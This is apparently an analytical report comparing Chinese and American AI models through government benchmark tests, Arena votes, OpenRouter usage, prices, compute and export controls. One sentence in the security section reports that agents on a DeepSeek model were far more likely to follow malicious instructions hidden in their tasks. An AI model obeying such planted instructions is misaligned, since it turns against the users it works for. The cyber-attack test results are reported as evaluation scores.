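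DeepSeek's V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports, and 34 points behind on PortBench, a held-out software test. Testing only on SWE-Bench Verified would have missed most of the gap. V4's score fell from 74% on the public test to 44% on PortBench, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a similar fall, from 73% to 41%, so the drop doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek trained V4 for the public test. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

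### GLM-5.2: six months overall, four in cybersecurity

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment a month later. The model's overall level matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. CAISI said it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

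Some of the drop from eight months to six may come from changes to CAISI's list of tests, because GLM-5.2 hardly outscored V4 on the tests that both took. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was 7 points ahead on the cybersecurity challenges, and the two were within about two points of each other on the other seven shared tests. CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a public test of skill at exploiting 41 known software flaws.

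Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. On the three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, at most about two points behind Mythos Preview.

To test the Chinese models fairly, CAISI ran them on its own servers with the settings their developers recommended. It first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out mistakes in the set-up. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had written, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

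CAISI's reports also cover security, which doesn't count toward the lag. In the September 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. None of the publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

### Britain's measure of the cyber lag

In July 2026 the British institute, AISI, published its first public analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had found internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the gap at four to eight months using other people's data.

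The new estimate combines two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, rated from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The longer tests take place in simulated company networks, where the model has to plan and carry out a multi-step attack on its own. One network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so V4's lag on this test was longer than the seven months in AISI's headline range.

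AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a cyber skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate the open-weight models, since it did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. It reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. According to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in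 cyberattack ability, study shows*, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the leading American models, which the institutes did not name.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. Irregular, which tested the model separately, was a little more favourable. At the end of 2025, every model it had evaluated scored zero on its suite of long scenarios. Closed models solved their first ones in early 2026, and Kimi K3 then solved its first. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* interprets this as a sign that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly ahead on the hardest ones, mainly because they were more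 reliable over long operations.

GLM-5.3 came out in August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's own scores of 84.5% on CyberGym, a public cyber test on which Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, and 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The Straits Times reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put its lag at about four months. In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

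Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16 points, less than its predecessor. In 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never called the tool that scores its work. After the testers changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The institute could not tell which of the three settings mattered most.

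The following table converts the testers' ExploitBench scores to percentages.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 21% | about 61%, best of three tries | 38% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21% | 52%, one try | 33% |
| Z.ai | – | 54% | – |

A tester that stopped after the first run would have reported about 4% for GLM-5.3 and concluded that Z.ai's models had got worse. Testers therefore have good reason to check their set-up against the developer's own figures, as CAISI does, even when they doubt those figures. CAISI's final score for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57% it had measured for Mythos Preview, which launched in April, and this fits a lag of about four months. The comparison is rough because CAISI may not have given Mythos Preview three tries.

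CAISI found a lag of four months, which is shorter than the six to seven months Epoch AI measured for GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

### The dispute over CAISI's method

A held-out test is useful because it is secret, but that also makes it hard to check. Nobody outside CAISI can see whether PortBench contains faulty tasks or favours the way American models write code. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help, but outsiders still couldn't rerun the test. They can check CAISI's results on public benchmarks, and the Japanese result for GLM-5.2 agrees closely with CAISI's. Epoch's private benchmarks also put open-weight models eight to ten months behind, in line with CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4, but neither comparison directly tests the PortBench scores.

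CAISI's cost comparison is weaker because it compared V4 with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI had excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, and no others were left. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. V4's list price was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's for new input but only about a fifth as much for input that the server had already stored. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the kind of work.

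The choice of reference model can change the conclusion. In September 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American model that had been 35% cheaper on average. AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, its nearest match on short cyber tasks, and found that tasks both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 with V4, at the developers' advertised prices. Depending on the comparison, V4 is either about as expensive as an American model of similar ability or about 45 times cheaper. CAISI's rule of excluding American models by their public scores may have helped DeepSeek. V4 does better on public benchmarks than on held-out ones, so the rule may have removed cheap American models that would have matched V4 on PortBench.

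CAISI also belongs to a government that treats China as a rival. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said in May that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady one.

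The two charts can be consistent. In CAISI's figures, V4 scored about as high as GPT-5 had eight months earlier, so the American frontier had gained about 460 points in eight months, or 200 points every three and a half months. If the leader speeds up, the gap in points grows even if the follower stays eight months behind. Unlike CAISI's scale, an index that averages percentages also tends to compress differences near the top of each test.

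Some of CAISI's findings are also hard to explain by political bias. It reported that V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests, gave GLM-5.3 a higher ExploitBench score than Z.ai had, and estimated a shorter cyber lag than Epoch did. An American agency could have reasons to exaggerate the dangers of Chinese models as well as their weaknesses, so the short cyber lag isn't proof of neutrality. The British and Japanese results are better evidence against bias, although both governments are American allies and AISI works closely with Western developers. These checks leave little reason to think that CAISI invented the gap, but they leave room for doubt about its size, because CAISI chose which domains to include and how much weight to give each.

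### When Chinese models come out ahead

A test by the Israeli company A Security, published on 23 November 2026, had a very different result. The company generated new web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them. It tested how many of the flaws DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI could find. DeepSeek's model found 93% in every run, the highest score, according to Infosecurity Magazine. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once over three runs. The other closed models did worse.

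Held-out questions therefore don't always favour American models, but the margins were small. Each application contained 14 flaws, so scores of 93% and 86% correspond to 13 and 12 flaws, and one flaw per application separated first place from third. The comparison included no Anthropic model, and the closed models the article names, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not the strongest on sale in late November.

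A Security also supplied a system of four agents and gave each model a list of 100 leads to follow, while AISI's models have to plan an attack of dozens of steps themselves. If closed models lead mainly because they stay reliable over long operations, as Irregular found, a test made of short tasks would show little of their advantage. Such a test may still be more useful to a company that wants to scan its own web applications.

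### One lag for each skill

The institutes' estimates vary with the task as much as with the model.

| Chinese model | Tester | Skill tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated networks | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains combined | 6 months |
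| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |

AISI warns that its cyber results can't be used to infer models' other abilities. One reason is that labs can train for particular skills. GLM's score on ExploitBench rose from 21% to at least 52% between June and August, but that doesn't show that GLM-5.3 improved as much at biology or translating programs. Mathematics benchmarks can't measure a lag because Chinese and American models all score about 95% or more.

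The frontier also advances at different speeds in different domains. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June, GLM-5.2 was near the level that leading models had reached in February, before those jumps, so it was only a few months behind but trailed the leaders by many points. AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

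In December, AISI reported results from its newest test, Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The article mentions no Chinese model. A Chinese model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol would probably also have failed every run, even if it trailed the leading models by only a few months.

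## User votes, downloads and prices

Users judge models by voting for the answers they like and by choosing which models to run and pay for. These standards are looser than those of government testers, who decide in advance what counts as success. The gap between Chinese and American models looks much smaller in user votes than in government tests, and by some measures of use Chinese models are far ahead.

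### From votes to a score

On Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, a user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then calculates the scores that best predict all the votes. If one model is d points ahead of another, the expected share of votes for the stronger model, counting a tie as half a vote for each, is

1 / (1 + 10⁻ˣ), where x = d / 400

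The method comes from chess, where players call such scores Elo ratings. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win 91% of the votes between them. Only the difference between two scores matters, as on Epoch AI's index.

### The gap that had "effectively closed"

Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 AI Index, published in April, that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7%. News outlets repeated the claim, including Fortune, where Rogelberg (2026) wrote that China had nearly closed the gap.

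The figure comes from Arena, where in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. A 39-point lead means voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena had set all its scores 1,000 points lower, the two models would have 503 and 464 points, and the same lead would be 8.4%. If the scores were 10,000 points higher, it would be 0.3%. The percentage also depends on which score is the divisor. Stanford gives the 49-point gap between Opus 4.6 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the text.

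The formula gives a more useful reading of the scores.

| Date | Leader and follower | Score gap | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model | 174 | 73% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 39 | 56% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |

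Chinese models almost drew level with American ones in February 2025 but then lost ground, so "closed" is a poor description of the gap over the following year. In March 2026, four American companies had a model above the best Chinese one, and the lowest of the four, OpenAI's, was 17 points ahead. Stanford's phrase is fairer as a comparison with 2023, when the American lead was much larger. The phrase is also easier to defend because the margins of error of many top models overlap, so a difference of a few points can be chance.

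### What voters can judge

Votes show whether people find an answer clear and useful for an everyday question, which most benchmarks don't measure. But Stanford HAI warns that people's preferences may not match correctness, and that voters can favour an answer because it is longer, written in a particular style or shown in a particular position. Its comparison uses Arena's "style control" scores, which partly correct for this by adjusting for length and formatting.

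Easy questions also shrink the gap. If both models answered 85% of users' questions equally well and split those votes evenly, the stronger model would need 87% of the votes on the remaining questions to lead by 39 points overall. A model with a narrow lead on Arena can therefore have a large lead on hard problems. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on a scale with almost the same unit as Arena's. CAISI scores whether a model solved a difficult task, while Arena voters often can't tell whether a long proof is right or won't spend an hour checking it.

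Developers in any country can also tune their models for Arena. Stanford cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025), which found that some companies could test several variants of a model privately, and that extra data from Arena improved a model's results on Arena-style tests. Meta, an American company, faced criticism in 2025 for using special variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings.

### Kimi K3's first place

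Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, the visible part of websites and apps, on 16 July 2026. It scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Kimi K3's predecessor had ranked 18th.

With a 48-point lead over Fable 5, Kimi K3 would be expected to win 57% of the votes between them. That lead is slightly larger than the 39-point American advantage in Arena's text ranking in March, so if that gap had "effectively closed", this contest is a draw too. Axios went further the next day with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's broader text ranking, though, Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, but had not reached first place. Moonshot itself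 said that the model still trailed the strongest proprietary systems overall, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*.

Later results supported Moonshot's caution. A week after the launch, the British and American institutes found Kimi K3 well behind in cyberattacks, and by September it had slipped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index. Front-end code suits a voting site because anyone can look at two web pages and choose the better one. Kimi K3's win is good evidence of skill at that kind of work, but little evidence of how well it handles tasks that take a model many hours.

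### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service through which developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It publishes the number of tokens each model processes, and these counts are the most widely cited measure of use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Chinese models averaged 13% of weekly tokens in 2025 and peaked at almost 30%, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

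Cheng (2026), of the consultancy Sinolytics, reports in *China's cheap AI flood* that Chinese models first processed more tokens than American ones in a week of February 2026, and more than four times as many by July. Bloomberg put Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter at about 60% in July. The stock-research site GuruFocus estimated 63% for the first week of that month, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

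The autumn figures come from two Yicai Global reports, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and from etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026).

| Week in 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Chinese | American | Chinese share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | At least 48% |
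| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | At least 53% |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 13.9 | At least 66% |

The November counts for each country cover only the nine most-used models. In the week to 22 November, models outside the top nine processed about 80 trillion tokens, more than a third of the total, and nobody has divided these by country. Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion total, so they lead however the rest are divided. But the usual headline that Chinese models processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones in the last week of November compares two incomplete totals.

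That ratio had been 5.8 a week earlier. It rose as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 went from 65 to 100 trillion tokens and the traffic of the American models on the list fell by 27%, after rising by almost 30% the week before. A measure that moves this fast mostly reflects the decisions of a few large customers or popular applications, rather than changes in model quality.

OpenRouter's data also excludes requests made through developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and companies' private servers, according to Yicai Global. The first three exclusions probably leave out more use of American models, since large companies can buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The last leaves out more use of Chinese models, because most of the best models that a company can run on its own servers are Chinese.

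### Downloads

BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* reports that Chinese models account for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and American models for 15.8%. It also reports that Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family by September 2025 and reached a billion downloads by January 2026. It cites a Stanford finding that 63% of newly adapted models are based on Chinese ones. BestHub is a second-hand source, but many others also report Qwen's lead over Llama.

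Download counts leave out the strongest American models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, because nobody can download them. The comparison is therefore between Chinese labs' main products and models such as Llama, which American companies treat as a sideline or have neglected. Download counts also don't measure use, since an engineer may try a model once and delete it, while a single copy on a company's server may answer thousands of customers a day.

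### Prices and revenues

Published price differences range from less than twofold to more than thirtyfold. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares the prices of DeepSeek's models with that of GPT-5.5 and includes an estimate by OpenRouter's analysts. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) attributes the figure of a thirtyfold difference to the House committees' report of November 2026.

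| Comparison | Source | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5, input tokens ($0.14 and $5.00 per million) | Fortune | 36 |
| Chinese and American models, largest difference | Uren | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 | Fortune | About 12 |
| Chinese open models and leading American ones (60–90% less) | Fortune | 2.5 to 10 |
| Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 (40% less) | Axios | 1.7 |

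The largest price gaps come from comparing a small Chinese model with an American flagship. Fortune calls V4 Pro's benchmark performance comparable to GPT-5.5's, but CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also found that it was not always cheaper than a small American model of similar ability. At launch, Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's models, and its discount was much smaller. Part of the Chinese price advantage is therefore the ordinary discount on a weaker model. State support may explain another part, though the company records give only weak evidence for that.

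Because Chinese models are priced low, their large lead in tokens also becomes a small lead in spending, or none. If the American models on OpenRouter's November list cost twelve times as much per token as the Chinese ones, customers would have spent about twice as much on the American models in the week to 22 November, despite using them for less than a fifth as many tokens. In the following week they would have spent about the same on each. Yicai Global concludes that foreign models remain highly competitive where customers pay for high-value tasks, and that Chinese labs struggle to earn income from their traffic.

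80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Open weights widen the difference because any cloud company can host a downloaded model and charge for it. A Chinese lab may therefore earn nothing from a token that OpenRouter counts as Chinese.

### What three American companies told Congress

The House committees' inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, is the best source on why companies choose Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) covers it in detail.

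- Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash tried models from at least six Chinese developers and deployed 25 model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.
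- Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so this use does not appear in any lab's revenue. According to Uren, all three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, response speed and flexibility. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility".

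Because the committees chose companies already known to use Chinese models, the answers help explain companies' motives but are poor evidence of how common such use is. The scale is also easy to overstate. DoorDash's threshold implies a minimum of only $125,000 across 25 model families. Cheng reports that Airbnb told CNBC its AI work runs mainly on American models and its use of Chinese ones is limited. House Homeland Security Committee investigators found much of the use hard to track. Sources also use the widely repeated 60% figure differently. Uren reports that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, "most of them Chinese", which implies a lower Chinese share than the 60% Bloomberg reported for July.

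### Why companies settle for less than the frontier

Most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model, according to Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A better score on research mathematics would not improve Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries, for example. If each summary required 2,000 tokens of input, that input would cost about $2,500 a day at GPT-5.5's price and $70 at DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Airbnb pays for servers instead of tokens, but any company that summarises text on this scale faces a similar choice.

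Companies also choose open-weight models because they can train them further on their own data. In August, Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to Thomson-1, a model it had developed from Qwen, and the legal technology firm Harvey trained its new model on top of Kimi K3, according to Fortune (2026). A company that wants to do this can't use Claude or GPT, however far ahead they are, and has to choose among open-weight models, where the American options are weaker.

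Usage among Chinese models also suggests that cost influences customers' choices. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores much higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Artificial Analysis's rebuilt index. But in the last week of November, the newer version of V4.1-Flash processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked below the top four models and so processed at most 12 trillion. If customers chose mainly on quality, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have processed more. The Chinese share of traffic also grew through November, while the best Chinese model fell further behind the leader on the index.

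Chinese models' share of use among American companies probably rose to 60% partly because the models became good enough for coding and for tasks with many steps. Price alone can't explain the rise, since DeepSeek was already cheap in early 2025, when few American companies used Chinese models. Cheng's summary of the shift, "Price, not capability", therefore goes a little too far. Wide use is evidence that Chinese labs have passed a fixed level of ability that many customers need. It can't show how far away the frontier is, since the leaders could double their advantage and Chinese models would still be able to do those customers' tasks.

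Use can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Anysphere's new owner, SpaceX, also develops the rival Grok models, and Chinese models will lose traffic if Cursor's users move to Grok.

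## Chips, computing power and total spending

Chip counts and spending figures show what resources a lab has, which helps to predict its next models, but they don't measure how good a model is. Unlike benchmarks, they are based on evidence such as customs records, company accounts and satellite images. By these measures, American developers have five to sixteen times as much computing power as Chinese developers, which seems hard to reconcile with Chinese models lagging by only months.

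### Counting a country's chips

Analysts convert AI chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e. The unit does not account for memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, counts as far less than one H100e, but its fast memory may let it run trained models better than an H100.

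ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route by which Chinese companies get chips.

| Route | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chip makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

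Company filings support the figures for legal purchases and most of the domestic total. The 2025 smuggling figure and the rental figure come from simulations that draw each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range. The smuggling simulation did this 200,000 times. The results depend heavily on the ranges chosen. When news broke of a plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

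ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. Trade statistics partly support the smuggling figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is close to the 1.8 million in the table's first three rows, though ChinaTalk took many of its counts from Epoch AI. Counting known data centres works less well for China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such counts as lower bounds.

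ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would be 14.4 million H100e. The ratio of US to Chinese compute depends on which compute is counted as Chinese.

| Chinese compute counted | H100e (million) | American compute per Chinese unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips only | 0.9 | 16 |
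| Adding legal imports | 1.4 | 11 |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.8 | 8 |
| Adding chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 5 |

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute cover the same range. Epoch AI gives China about 10% of the world's compute, for a ratio of 7 to 1. War on the Rocks gives China 15% and the United States about three-quarters, or 5 to 1. 80,000 Hours says 16 to 1, which matches the first row, although it may instead reflect a newer American total.

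Comparisons of what labs can train should include the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs, because the distance slows communication, but a lab can move its data first and then train entirely at the foreign site. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

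### Computing power by lab

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time, reporting 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into chips and estimates the other labs' totals from financial filings, analysts' figures and data-centre records. It puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million, Anthropic's at 1.2 million, Meta's lab's at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI's at 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

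Chinese labs disclose less than Western labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

If DeepSeek spent all 156.5 billion yuan it raised in 2026 on servers with eight Nvidia B300 chips, at the Chinese price of 19 million yuan per server, it would get about 66,000 chips. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk assumes for the similar B200, the total would equal about 165,000 H100s, less than a tenth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. DeepSeek would still have to pay for buildings, power and staff. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

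### Money on like terms

Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude Chinese state funds and the money that large technology companies in both countries spend from their own profits.

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimates that Chinese guidance funds invest about $16 billion a year in AI companies, broadly defined. It puts American civilian spending on AI research at $2.8 billion and estimates, with low confidence, that China's central government spends about the same. It also cites a projection that American AI capital spending would exceed $320 billion in 2025. The Renmin University estimate for China, which includes the state telecoms companies, is 490 billion yuan, or about $68 billion at that year's exchange rate.

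| Running total, billions of dollars | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 286 | 12 | 23 |
| Adding government research and guidance funds | 289 | 31 | 9 |
| Adding companies' capital spending | 609 | 99 | 6 |

Adding state money more than halves the ratio of American to Chinese spending, and adding company spending brings it down to about 6. But the totals count some money twice. Guidance funds mix public and private capital, so Stanford's figure may already include part of the $16 billion. Leaving out the $16 billion raises the final ratio to about 7. American labs also use investors' money to rent data centres from the cloud companies whose construction spending appears in the last row. Counting only capital spending gives a ratio of just under 5.

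Epoch AI notes that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices, so some of the American companies' spending buys the same kind of work at a higher price. But Chinese companies get much less computing power per dollar when they buy domestic chips. Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, if the Huawei chip costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes.

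### Export controls and the ways around them

After the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic power. The United States banned those chips a year later. Nvidia then sold about 1.5 million H20s to China before the United States restricted that chip too in April 2025.

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on exporting chips such as the H200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it began reviewing exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, subject to testing in the United States and checks on who uses the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Beijing told its AI companies to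 hold off buying them, to protect the domestic chip industry. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on global access to AI chips, and Chinese companies may also have used this gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters that such sales had needed licences all along.

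Enforcement has worked in some cases. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

### Chinese chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. The Ascend chips are also much less powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

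High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. About 750,000 of this year's chips use slower memory, which is suited to reading prompts. About 510,000 more use stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and only about 240,000, or 16%, use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The stockpile should run out this year, and with domestic memory alone Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

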